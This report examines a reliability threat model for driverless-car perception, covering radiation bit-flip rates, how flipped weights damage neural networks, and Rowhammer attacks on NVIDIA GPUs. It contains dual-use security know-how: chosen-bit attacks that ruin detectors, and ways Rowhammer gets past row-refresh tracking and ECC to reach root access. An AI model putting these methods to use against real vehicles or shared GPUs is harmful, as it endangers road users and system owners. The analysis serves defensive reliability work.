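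An attack might be hard to recognise. If a compromised network missed a pedestrian, the crash could look like an ordinary perception error, and a restart could remove the evidence from memory. CCC points out that the protections on Tesla's computer also keep outside investigators from the camera recordings and sensor data, so they may not be able to check. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence that such attacks are rare than that they have never happened.

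## How often does radiation flip bits in a vehicle's computer?

Radiation reaches every car and can flip bits even when the software has no flaw. Measured rates vary widely. In chips running continuously at sea level, radiation might disturb a result once every five years in one embedded chip and once every three thousand years in another. The threat model assumes that a healthy module lasts a far shorter time, 1523 seconds (about 25 minutes) on average.

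### From a cosmic ray to a wrong bit

Much of the radiation that disturbs chips on the ground originates in space. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in the following steps:

1. Cosmic rays hit the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. Slides by Rech give a rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level.
2. A neutron has no electric charge, so it usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally it hits a silicon nucleus and knocks out charged fragments.
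3. The fragments free electrons along their path. A nearby transistor collects some of this charge, which causes a short pulse of current.
4. Static memory (SRAM), the kind on the processor chip itself, stores a bit in two small circuits that hold each other in position. If the pulse switches one circuit, that circuit switches the other. The cell then holds the opposite bit until the software or hardware rewrites it.

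Radiation can also strike the logic circuits that do the calculating. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) explain that the resulting current spike may cause an error if a storage element latches it. If the spike arrives between latching moments, it fades without effect.

*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) lists alpha particles and cosmic rays as typical causes of flipped weights. Alpha particles come from traces of radioactive elements in the chip's own materials, so altitude does not affect them. Because they are charged, they free electrons directly.

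Slow neutrons, called thermal neutrons, cause upsets mainly through boron-10, an isotope that some manufacturing processes leave in the chip. A boron-10 nucleus that absorbs a neutron splits into two charged particles. *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units* (Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues, 2022) reports that object detectors on one chip were about 25 times less sensitive to thermal neutrons than to fast ones. The paper gives no failure rate for thermal neutrons on the road, because their number depends on the surroundings.

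### Altitude, manufacturing process and voltage

The atmosphere absorbs much of the shower, so the neutron rate rises with altitude. *Assessment of radiation induced soft error* (2024) estimates that the rate of silent corruption for a YOLO object detector on crewless boats is nine times higher on Lake Titicaca, about 3,800 metres up in the Andes, than at sea level.

*Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) puts the mean time to failure of a neural-network accelerator at four months at 40,000 feet, or 87 months if one ignores errors that leave the classification correct. The neutron rate at an airliner's cruising altitude is several hundred times that at sea level, so the four months would be roughly a century on the ground.

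A lower supply voltage leaves less charge holding each bit, so a weaker pulse can flip it. Shrinking a cell also reduces this charge, but it makes the cell a smaller target. Because these effects work against each other, chip makers measure the bit-flip rate of each new manufacturing process.

*Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) describes how NVIDIA measures bit flips caused by radiation. Engineers put test chips in a neutron beam, loaded them with known patterns of bits, waited five minutes and counted the changes. They repeated this at several voltages and used the results to decide how much error correction a design needs. Circuit details can also affect how easily bits flip. In one process, the storage elements in the logic were much less sensitive when they held only zeros, which the engineers traced to a larger inverter and an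 extra transistor that the layout had created unintentionally.

### From a neutron beam to a failure rate

Engineers give these rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Measuring them under natural radiation would take too long, so researchers use a beam about a billion times as intense. At ChipIR, a British facility, one minute in the beam corresponds to 1,844 years at ground level (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025, *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*).

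The conversion has two steps. Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the cross-section, which is the area of an imaginary target that produces an error whenever a neutron hits it. Multiplying by the natural neutron rate and by a billion hours gives

FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹.

*Trikarenos* (2024) reports neutron test results for a chip of the same name, which has about 2.56 million bits of SRAM made in a 28-nanometre process. The SRAM had 18,786 bit-flips after exposure to 6.88 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, which gives a cross-section of 2.73 × 10⁻⁸ cm². This corresponds to one flip in about 320 years, a rate of 355 FIT for the whole chip or about 140 FIT per million bits.

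A large processor has far more memory. At the same rate per bit, 50 megabytes of SRAM would have about 56,000 FIT, or one flip every two years of continuous operation. This rate does not apply to weights in main memory, because DRAM stores bits differently.

The conversion assumes that errors increase in proportion to the number of neutrons and that the beam has the same mix of energies as natural radiation. These assumptions aren't always safe. When Gupta and colleagues weakened the beam tenfold, they measured much higher error rates than expected and concluded that chips with smaller features need better measurements of low-energy neutrons.

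### Beam tests of object detectors

Absolute rates are easier to find for small embedded chips than for the computers in driverless cars. Rech Junior and colleagues tested Google's Coral, a low-power chip that runs neural networks with 8-bit integers and has no error correction on its input buffers. Multiplying their cross-sections by the natural neutron rate gives these results in FIT:

| Object detector | Silent corruption | Corruption that changed the detections | Crashes and hangs |
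|---|---|---|---|
| MobileDet, 90 kinds of object | 713 | 34 | 8 |
| MobileNet V2, 90 kinds of object | 716 | 5 | 6 |
| MobileNet V2, retrained for 14 kinds of object | 408 | 5 | 2 |

The researchers counted a detection as changed if the number or type of objects was different, or if an object's box had shifted so far that it overlapped the original by less than half. Most corruption was much milder. When they ran single layers of calculation on the chip, 91% of the corrupted values were off by exactly one, for example 81 instead of 80.

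Coelho and colleagues tested the same chip with vision transformers, a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to each other. Silent corruption was again far more common than crashes, and it rarely changed the classification. A transformer with 16 attention heads, the units that relate parts of the image, had 5.3 times the silent-corruption rate of a smaller one with eight. These networks classified small pictures and did not locate objects on a road.

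A more recent test produced a much higher rate. *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,018 errors in an embedded chip that was recognising targets, after exposure to 8.25 × 10⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. That converts to about 22,000 FIT, or one error every five years. However, 99.97% of these errors were changes in recognition accuracy or running time, and some were improvements. A single lasting flip may also have caused several recorded errors. The figure is therefore closer to a rate of disturbances than of dangerous mistakes.

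Some chips have logic that engineers can reconfigure, and a flip in the memory that stores the configuration changes the circuit. Brown (2026), in *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, injected such faults into a chip running YOLO. Up to 9% of the injected faults caused silent corruption or a hang, but this figure does not measure how often such faults occur.

### Wrong answers and crashes

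Of the measured outcomes, silent corruption that changes the detections is closest to the compromised state (C), and a crash or hang is closest to the non-operational state (N). On the Coral chip, MobileDet had about four wrong detections for every crash, whereas MobileNet V2 had slightly more crashes than wrong detections.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the Tesla K40 and the V100, with YOLO, Faster R-CNN and an image classifier. Crashes and hangs were more frequent than silent corruption in every configuration. In YOLOv3, only 21% to 27% of the silent corruptions changed the detections, so crashes and hangs outnumbered wrong detections by more than three to one. The team published only relative rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, so the results can't be converted to FIT.

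The test set-up explains much of the difference. The Coral chip does little except arithmetic, and its driver software ran on a separate small computer outside the beam. A GPU also schedules thousands of threads and exchanges data with the main processor, and a fault in either activity can stop the program. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues, 2022) lists illegal memory accesses and interface errors among the more likely causes of crashes.

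A car computer that combines processor and accelerator on one chip exposes all of these parts to radiation, so it probably behaves more like the GPUs. If so, radiation would usually take a module directly from healthy to non-operational, a transition that the Petri net does not include.

The beam tests also provide little information about how long a wrong answer lasts, so they do not distinguish brief errors from the lasting compromise in the threat model.

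### What error-correcting memory leaves behind

Error-correcting code (ECC) works very well on the memory it covers, and in the Trikarenos test it corrected all 18,786 flips. The chip's scrubber, a circuit that regularly reads through the memory, repairs single flips before a second one can land in the same word. One neutron can also flip several neighbouring bits at once, so designers interleave the memory, placing neighbouring cells in different words so that the code can still correct the flips.

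ECC does not cover the circuits that move and process the data. Jha and colleagues list registers, arithmetic circuits, the processor's pipeline stages and its flip-flops (the small storage elements between logic circuits) as examples. The two data-centre GPUs, however, do protect their registers with ECC.

In the GPU tests, switching on ECC reduced silent corruption by about a factor of ten in plain matrix multiplication, but by only 14% to 22% in the neural networks. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues explain that the networks would have tolerated many of the flips that ECC corrects. The remaining faults come from unprotected circuits and tend to be worse. For instance, a strike on the scheduler can corrupt the results of 32 threads at once.

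Some of their figures are hard to accept at face value. In the first version of YOLO, the share of silent corruptions that changed the detections rose from 8% without ECC to 61% with it, while total silent corruptions fell by 21%. These numbers would mean that ECC made wrong detections six times as frequent. ECC has no obvious way to cause such an increase, so small counts or differences between test runs may have distorted the percentages. The results still give no evidence that ECC reduces wrong detections on these GPUs.

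ECC also turned some silent errors into crashes, because the GPU stops the program when it finds two flips in one word. This raised the rate of crashes and hangs by up to 30%. A module that crashes this way moves from compromised (C) to non-operational (N), which is usually safer if the repair is quick. For weights, Raji and colleagues propose that the hardware instead set a weight to zero when it detects a double flip, and carry on. They tested this on a small network for handwritten digits with up to one bit in ten flipped, far more than natural radiation causes.

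*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) supports the view that faults in logic look different from single flips in memory. It describes a simulation of faults in the individual logic gates of a modern GPU, which ran for more than three million simulator hours. Only a minority of the results with flipped bits had a single wrong bit. Other faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Memory ECC would not catch these errors, because the results are already wrong when they reach the memory.

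### The target of 10 FIT

ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to Jha and colleagues, it requires a driverless car's main chip to have less than 10 residual FIT at the highest safety level. Residual failures are those that get past the safety mechanisms and violate a safety goal, such as avoiding a collision. Ten FIT is one such failure in 100 million hours. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, that rate would result in three or four failures a year.

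The limit applies to failures, not raw bit-flips. The 50 megabytes of SRAM in the earlier example would have a flip rate 5,600 times the allowed failure rate, but the chip could still comply because ECC would correct nearly all the flips, and many of the rest would be harmless or would trigger the car's fallback.

MobileDet's rate of wrong detections on the Coral chip, 34 FIT, is a closer comparison and is more than three times the limit. But not every wrong detection violates a safety goal, because the car may detect the object correctly a tenth of a second later. The Coral is also a general-purpose chip without the protection that a safety-critical car computer would have.

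### Where the 1523 seconds come from

Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel Labs and Mobileye, wanted to estimate how often a driverless car would have a severe collision because its perception system missed another vehicle. They calculated the figure as follows:

1. They ran PointPillars, an academic lidar detector, on 25,200 recorded frames covering 5,040 seconds of driving. It made three dangerous misses, which lasted 17 frames in total.
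2. They counted each of the 17 frames as a separate error. This gives one error every 296 seconds, or 12.1 an hour. (The paper prints "errors/second", which is a slip.)
3. From drone recordings of German motorways, they estimated that a car spends about 20% of its time in situations where such a miss would cause a collision.
4. Dividing 296 seconds by this share gives about 1,490 seconds, close to the published 1523. The small difference probably comes from rounding.

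The result, 25 minutes, is a modelled mean time between severe collisions. Oboril and colleagues meant it to demonstrate their method and expected a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better. They assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is stationary and the driverless car is travelling at the speed limit. They put the rate for human drivers on German motorways at one severe accident in 130,000 hours. If the three misses count as three errors instead of 17, the modelled mean time rises to more than two hours.

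Wen and colleagues use the figure both for the time until a healthy module becomes compromised and for the time until a compromised module stops responding. Neither use is appropriate, because the lidar detector's misses were the ordinary errors of a healthy module. Nobody had attacked the detector or damaged its memory. The threat model already includes such errors in p, the error rate of a healthy module, so using them to set the rate of compromise counts them twice. Oboril and colleagues mention that their method could include a separate rate for hardware faults such as radiation-induced bit-flips, but they did not estimate one.

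### The same module with a mean time of 10,000 hours

A mean time of 1523 seconds equals about 2.4 billion FIT. The measured rates are far lower:

| Event | FIT | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise of a healthy module in the threat model | 2,400,000,000 | 25 minutes |
| Compromise with a mean time of 10,000 hours | 100,000 | 1.1 years |
| Any recorded disturbance in the RK3588 test | 22,000 | 5 years |
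| Wrong detection by MobileDet on the Coral chip | 34 | 3,400 years |
| ISO 26262 limit for the highest safety level | 10 | 11,400 years |

Even 10,000 hours is therefore pessimistic for radiation, at least compared with these chips. If the other values from 2025 stay the same, a single module with this mean time spends only 0.004% of its time compromised. Its reliability is

0.99996 × (1 − 0.0629) + 0.00004 × (1 − 0.2404) = 0.937,

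compared with 0.848 for 1523 seconds. Only about one wrong answer in 6,000 now comes from the compromised state. Nearly all the others are ordinary misclassifications, so a better network would improve reliability far more than protection against bit-flips.

This result requires a compromised module to stop and be repaired after about 25 minutes. If the compromise also lasted 10,000 hours, reliability would fall back to 0.848. But if the car loaded a clean copy for each one-hour trip, it would spend about 0.005% of its driving time with a compromised module, and reliability would again be 0.937.

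Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their time parameters are "naturally hard to estimate and highly scenario-dependent". They interpret the time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw and harm the module without crashing it. On that reading, the figure of 1523 seconds applies to a car already under attack. Beam tests cannot refute it, but no measurement of attacks supports it.

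They also varied the mean time to compromise between 100 and 7,000 seconds to see how much it affected their results. Even the upper end, just under two hours, implies more than 20,000 times as many compromises as there were disturbances of any kind in the RK3588 test. The range would have to extend to years to cover a car that faces only radiation.

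## What does a flipped bit do to a neural network?

Most single bit-flips in a neural network have no visible effect, but a few can make it useless. The outcome depends on the number the bit belongs to, its position in that number and the calculations that follow.

### One weight in four number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent and the rest hold the fraction. The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and an ordinary value is

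(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction).

FP16 stores a weight of 0.5 with the exponent 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. If the lowest fraction bit flips, the weight becomes about 0.5005. The other 14 possible flips give values from −0.5 to 1.

The 32-bit format FP32 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, both have eight exponent bits. In either format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 multiplies the value by 2^128.

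The 8-bit integer format INT8 instead stores a weight as a whole number of equal steps, from −128 to 127. Engineers choose the step size to fit the network's weights. With steps of 1/128, a weight of 0.5 is 64 steps. The worst flip moves it by 128 steps, to −64.

| Format | 0.5 after the top exponent bit flips (INT8: top bit) | 0.5 after the lowest bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.50000006 |
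| bfloat16 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.504 |
| FP16 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| INT8, steps of 1/128 | −0.5 | 0.508 |

In all three floating-point formats, the top exponent bit is 0 for any number with a magnitude below 2, which includes most weights. Flipping it therefore usually makes the weight much larger. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that when an exponent bit flips from 1 to 0, the weight shrinks towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the weight's original magnitude.

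The effect of a flip also depends on the original value. In FP16, the flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 turns 0.001 into only about 66. The same flip turns a weight between 1 and 2 into "not a number" (NaN), the code for an invalid result, and a weight of exactly 1 into infinity. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped the same bit in many different values inside a small image classifier. Accuracy fell sharply for some ranges of values and hardly changed for others.

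### How a layer hides or spreads the error

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the products. With an input of 0.2, the damaged FP16 weight contributes about 6,554 to the sum instead of 0.1. With an input of 0, it contributes nothing. Later steps can then hide the error or pass it on:

- **Activation functions.** The common function ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so it removes a huge negative value but passes on a huge positive one. ReLU6 also caps the result at 6.
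- **Pooling.** Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a small patch, so it would select the 6,554. Averaging four values would reduce it to about 1,640.
- **Normalisation.** Batch normalisation rescales values with averages stored during training, so a huge value remains far larger than the rest. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, calculates the average and spread from the current values, including the wrong one. Suppose 767 values lie between −1 and 1 and one is 6,554. Layer normalisation reduces the outlier to about 28 but squeezes all the others to within 0.01 of each other, so later layers can hardly tell them apart.

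The effect of normalisation varies between networks. In *CREATE* (2026), injected errors strongly skewed the normalised values in a robot's planning model but had a milder effect in its controller.

NaN spreads more reliably than a large number, because any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. NaN can also appear partway through a calculation. In FP16, the largest finite number is 65,504, so doubling 32,768 gives infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN.

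Sigmoid activation functions map any finite number into a small range, but a NaN input still gives NaN. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that in two networks with sigmoid-type functions, almost all errors from flips in the top exponent bit came from weights between 1 and 2, which the flips had turned into NaN.

### Weights, activations and instructions

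A bit-flip in a convolutional layer's weights can affect the whole image, because the layer applies the same small set of weights at every position. A bit-flip in an activation first affects only one position, and its effect depends on the camera image being processed.

Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Global Clipper*, injected both kinds of fault into object detectors, flipping only the sign and exponent bits of 32-bit numbers. Some flips made the detector report objects that were not there, and others made it miss real ones. One flipped weight bit per image lowered the transformer-based detector DINO-DETR from 86.9 to 81.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy score for driving scenes.

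The researchers report a faulty-detection rate of about 6% without protection. If flips in the 23 fraction bits are harmless, a flip anywhere in the number would cause a faulty detection only about 1.7% of the time.

The effect of a flip in the program's instructions is harder to predict, because it can change what the program does instead of one number. The program normally crashes if the resulting instruction is invalid, but it may continue with wrong results if the instruction is valid. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) cites an experiment by Gaine and colleagues in which making a microcontroller skip a single instruction while running a small 8-bit network could change the prediction or cause persistent errors.

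### The 2019 study that flipped bits one at a time

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) was the first broad study of single bit-flips in network weights. The researchers tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value.

The researchers flipped every bit of every weight in eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Doing the same for the large classifier VGG16 would have taken about 942 days, so in the five largest networks they flipped only the top exponent bit, in samples of 20,000 weights, and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images.

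Between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable in 18 of the 19 networks. The exception was a digit network, in which 99% were vulnerable. Its activation function lets negative values through, so large negative errors could also spread. The researchers report the direction of the flips for five networks, and in those, every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1.

A vulnerable weight usually has only one or two dangerous bits among its 32, so far fewer than half of all random flips are dangerous. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues estimated that a flip at a random position had at least a 1.3% chance of causing serious damage. A single error rate for compromised modules (p′) therefore fits bit-flips as poorly as it fits attacks on the framework.

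### Random flips in newer tests

Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier that also serves as the first part of many object detectors. It has about 25.6 million weights, or 410 million bits in bfloat16. Hong and colleagues found 48% of its weights vulnerable to a top-exponent flip, and one flip in 16 hits that bit. Together, these figures give a rough prediction to compare with the newer test:

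| Share of bits flipped | Average number of flips in the weights | Predicted chance of serious damage | Result in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.4 | 1% | accuracy essentially unchanged |
| 1 in 100 million | 4 | 12% | most runs reasonably accurate, some near zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 41 | 71% | most runs near zero |

The prediction agrees well with the results, but it leaves out flips in activations, so the true chance should be somewhat higher. Natural radiation would take a long time to cause this much damage. At the rate measured in the Trikarenos chip's on-chip memory, one bit in 100 million would flip in about eight years, assuming no error correction and no reloading.

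Ko and colleagues also found that two language models failed at much lower flip rates, and they suggest that transformers amplify errors. However, the smaller model calculated about 156 billion activations per test, so the same flip rate produced far more flips than in ResNet-50. Sved and colleagues injected one fault at a time and found transformer-based detectors generally more resilient than convolutional ones. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence that vision transformers are fragile.

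Baradaran et al. (2025) tested three families of vision transformers in *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*. Accuracy dropped abruptly as the flip rate rose, and larger models were more vulnerable, perhaps partly because they contain more bits. The researchers excluded flips of the top exponent bit to avoid persistent NaN and infinite values, so their results understate the danger to an unprotected network.

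### Why a chosen flip is so much worse

A neuron often adds hundreds of weighted inputs, so a small change to one weight rarely changes the network's output. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can look for the few weights that matter most. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, studied flips of the sign bit, which turn a weight of 0.5 into −0.5. In many of the 48 image classifiers they tested, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. With ten chosen flips, 43 of the 48 lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

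One chosen flip was enough to ruin object detectors. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Before | After one chosen sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Mask R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8-seg | 0.33 | 0.05 |

In one picture, the damaged Mask R-CNN still outlined a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label. YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail.

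The newer results show that sign flips can severely damage large networks. Hong and colleagues had concluded otherwise, but they had tested sign bits only in the small digit networks.

Methods for finding damaging flips rank weights mainly by size and gradient. Size matters because reversing the sign of a large weight changes it more. The gradient measures how strongly the network's output or error responds to a small change in the weight. Engineers use similar rankings to shrink networks by removing the least important weights. Earlier attacks needed many trial runs and usually sample images, whereas the attack by Galil and colleagues needed no real images and at most one run.

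Storing weights as 8-bit integers does not prevent this. In an INT8 version of ResNet-50, one chosen flip removed 99.4% of the accuracy, and four flips did about the same to the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The design of the output stage can matter more. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined 8-bit models that control robots. Models that calculate an action directly failed at their tasks after one to five chosen flips, but a design that refines each action in steps required about 100 to 300.

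All these tests changed the stored weights in software, so they measure the damage from a flip and not the difficulty of causing it.

### Limiting the range of values

A simple protection is to limit the values a layer can pass on. When Hong and colleagues used ReLU6 in the classifier AlexNet, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%. However, changing the activation function often requires retraining the network.

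Sved and colleagues added range limits to trained detectors instead. They recorded the normal range of values in each layer, then set anything outside it to zero, along with infinity and NaN. In DINO-DETR, this reduced faulty detections to nearly zero for flipped activations and to less than about 3% for flipped weights. A second detector, Lite-DETR, needed a modified version, which reduced faulty detections caused by flipped activations from 4.5% to 0.5%. Range limits are a poor defence against a deliberately chosen sign flip, since the resulting values may fall within the normal range.

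Quantisation, which converts a network to a format with fewer possible values, limits the damage from flipped bits in the weights. Breier and colleagues stored four classifiers on a memory chip and disturbed it with electromagnetic pulses. After one pulse, the floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy, mainly because damaged exponents produced NaN values. The 8-bit version of VGG-11 still classified about 70% of images correctly.

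A car that already uses 8-bit weights, as Tesla's did in 2019, has this protection without further changes. But software often stores the step size in floating point, and a flipped bit there can rescale many weights at once.

### Codes built into the weights

Baradaran and colleagues used the lowest fraction bit of each weight as a check bit, setting it so that the weight had an even number of ones. If the count later became odd, the system set the weight to zero, which is close to the correct value for most weights. With this protection, their vision transformers remained reliable until about one bit in 100,000 had flipped. The method needs no extra memory, while a rival method that checks the network's matrix multiplications needs 25% more.

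This check also detects a single chosen sign flip, but it misses two flips in the same weight. *UniCASE* (2026) notes that single flips are still the most common, but flips in neighbouring cells are becoming more likely as memory shrinks. The method by Raji and colleagues, which sets a weight to zero after a double flip, increases the circuit area by 47.5%.

Ko and colleagues protect the approximate size of each number instead of its exact bits. The memory controller assigns every value to a range and stores check bits for the ranges. If a flip moves a value into a different range, the controller replaces it with a typical value from the original range. The method uses the 16 check bits that GPU memory already provides for every 256 data bits, and it can handle two completely corrupted 32-bit numbers in each 256-bit block.

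With this protection, ResNet-50 stayed close to its normal accuracy until one bit in 10 million had flipped, about ten times the rate at which the unprotected network failed. The circuits need about 21,900 simple logic gates, and in simulation they slowed a GPU by 0.008% on average. Program code still needs ordinary, exact error correction. The hardware version also appears to check only exponents, so an attacker could probably flip a chosen sign bit undetected.

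Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, build an error check into the network's arithmetic, for example by adjusting a layer's weights so that its outputs, before the activation function, always add up to zero. A different total reveals an error in the weights or the calculation. Detecting an error takes little computation, but finding and repairing the faulty weights requires solving an optimisation problem, which could be too slow to finish between camera frames. In a small digit network, the method coped with up to 210 wrong weights out of about 200,000 in one layer. The injected errors were mostly smaller than 4, so the test did not cover the enormous values that exponent flips can produce.

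Another way to save memory is to protect only the most important weights. Galil and colleagues tested this against an older attack that could make up to ten chosen flips. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost:

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
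| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

The researchers write that protecting 1% stopped the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost almost half its accuracy. MobileNet-V2 is a compact network designed for phones and other small devices, so protecting 1% may not be enough for a small network in a car.

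## Can an attacker flip bits on purpose?

An attacker who can run a program on a vulnerable computer can use a method called Rowhammer to flip bits in memory that the program has no permission to write. Rowhammer works on several NVIDIA workstation graphics cards, and in 2026 researchers made it work on one with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on. The evidence for car computers is less direct.

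### How reading one row disturbs the next

Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the computer has to refresh every row many times a second. In GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, each row is refreshed at least every 32 milliseconds.

The chip activates a whole row to read any part of it, and each activation makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. A program that activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips. The next refresh preserves the wrong value, so the flip lasts until software writes to that cell again. The attacker's program never accesses the altered row, so the usual limits on which addresses a program may use do not prevent the attack.

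Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, list the number of activations that produced the first flip in earlier tests of several types of memory. The last row of the table is their own measurement:

| Memory | Activations before the first flip |
|---|---|
| DDR3 | 139,000 |
| HBM2 | about 20,000 |
| DDR4 | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 | 4,800 |
| GDDR6 | about 12,000 |

Their GPU program reached nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period, about 40 times the number needed for GDDR6. The problem has grown as memory cells have shrunk. *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation via New Experimental Insights* (2024) describes a 2020 study that tested 1,580 DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4 chips and found the problem was worse in newer generations.

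Chip makers responded with target row refresh, which tracks the rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers get past it by filling it with other rows. Newer standards give the chip extra time for these refreshes or have it count the activations of every row. In 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used either method.

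### From one weight to the whole computer

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues attacked four banks, or sections of memory, on an NVIDIA A6000 and found eight flips, with at least one in every bank. They then aimed a flip at the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight in a neural network, which makes the weight enormous. They report that a single flip reduced the accuracy of each of the five image classifiers they tested to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

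The attacker in this experiment shares the card with the victim, as customers of a cloud service sometimes do. Only a few memory cells are weak enough to flip, so the attacker cannot choose just any bit. The attacker finds a weak cell in memory occupied by their own program, then frees that memory when the victim's weights are likely to be loaded there. This is less precise than the chosen flips that Galil and colleagues made in software, but the attack doesn't need that precision, because Hong and colleagues had found that nearly half the weights in a typical classifier are vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit.

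Three attacks in 2026 targeted page tables instead of weights. A page table maps each address a program uses to physical memory, and NVIDIA's cards keep these tables in the same memory as ordinary data. If a flip redirects one of the attacker's addresses to a page table, the attacker can write new entries and reach everything on the card. *GPUBreach* used this access to steal cryptographic keys. It also altered one branch instruction in a neural network's GPU code, which cut the network's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

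Page-table attacks remove GPUHammer's main limitation, because one flip in a weak cell is enough to let the attacker rewrite any weight of any network on the card, including the few that matter most. If three perception modules shared the card, the attacker could corrupt them all at once, which the Petri net does not model.

The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went on to take over the main computer, but only with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GPUBreach succeeded even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the card is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver trusts. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GPUs tested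 with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable.

All four attacks produced so few bit-flips that two almost never fell in the same protected word, so ECC could correct them.

### Thousands of times more flips

That changed with GPUThor, which activates the rows next to its target up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, ran both attacks on four banks of each of four NVIDIA cards, with ECC off. They also measured how long each attack took to gain root access:

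| Card | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Time to root access, GPUHammer | Time to root access, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,000 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,000 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

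The figures per gigabyte are projections, because four banks hold only a quarter or half a gigabyte. These projections approach the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the best attack on ordinary DDR4 memory has achieved.

The A5000 had by far the most flips, although its weakest cell needed more activations to flip (15,800) than the weakest cell of any other card tested. The number of activations before the first flip is therefore a poor guide to how many flips a sustained attack will cause in a type of memory.

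### What error correction does to the three states

ECC on these cards adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data, so it can correct only one flip per 16 bytes. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards, all of which would have exceeded this limit. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. The A6000 had 53 double flips among its 57,247 flips, or roughly one in a thousand, so ECC would have corrected nearly all of them.

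Errors that ECC cannot correct are still a problem. The researchers attacked the A6000 again with ECC switched on, spending about a day on each of four memory banks, and caused 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. They could not repeat this test on the other three cards because the cloud provider that rented them out did not let them switch ECC on.

After a double flip, the driver ends every program on the GPU, and nothing runs there until a reset. In the threat model, every module on the GPU becomes non-operational (N) at once, without first spending any significant time compromised.

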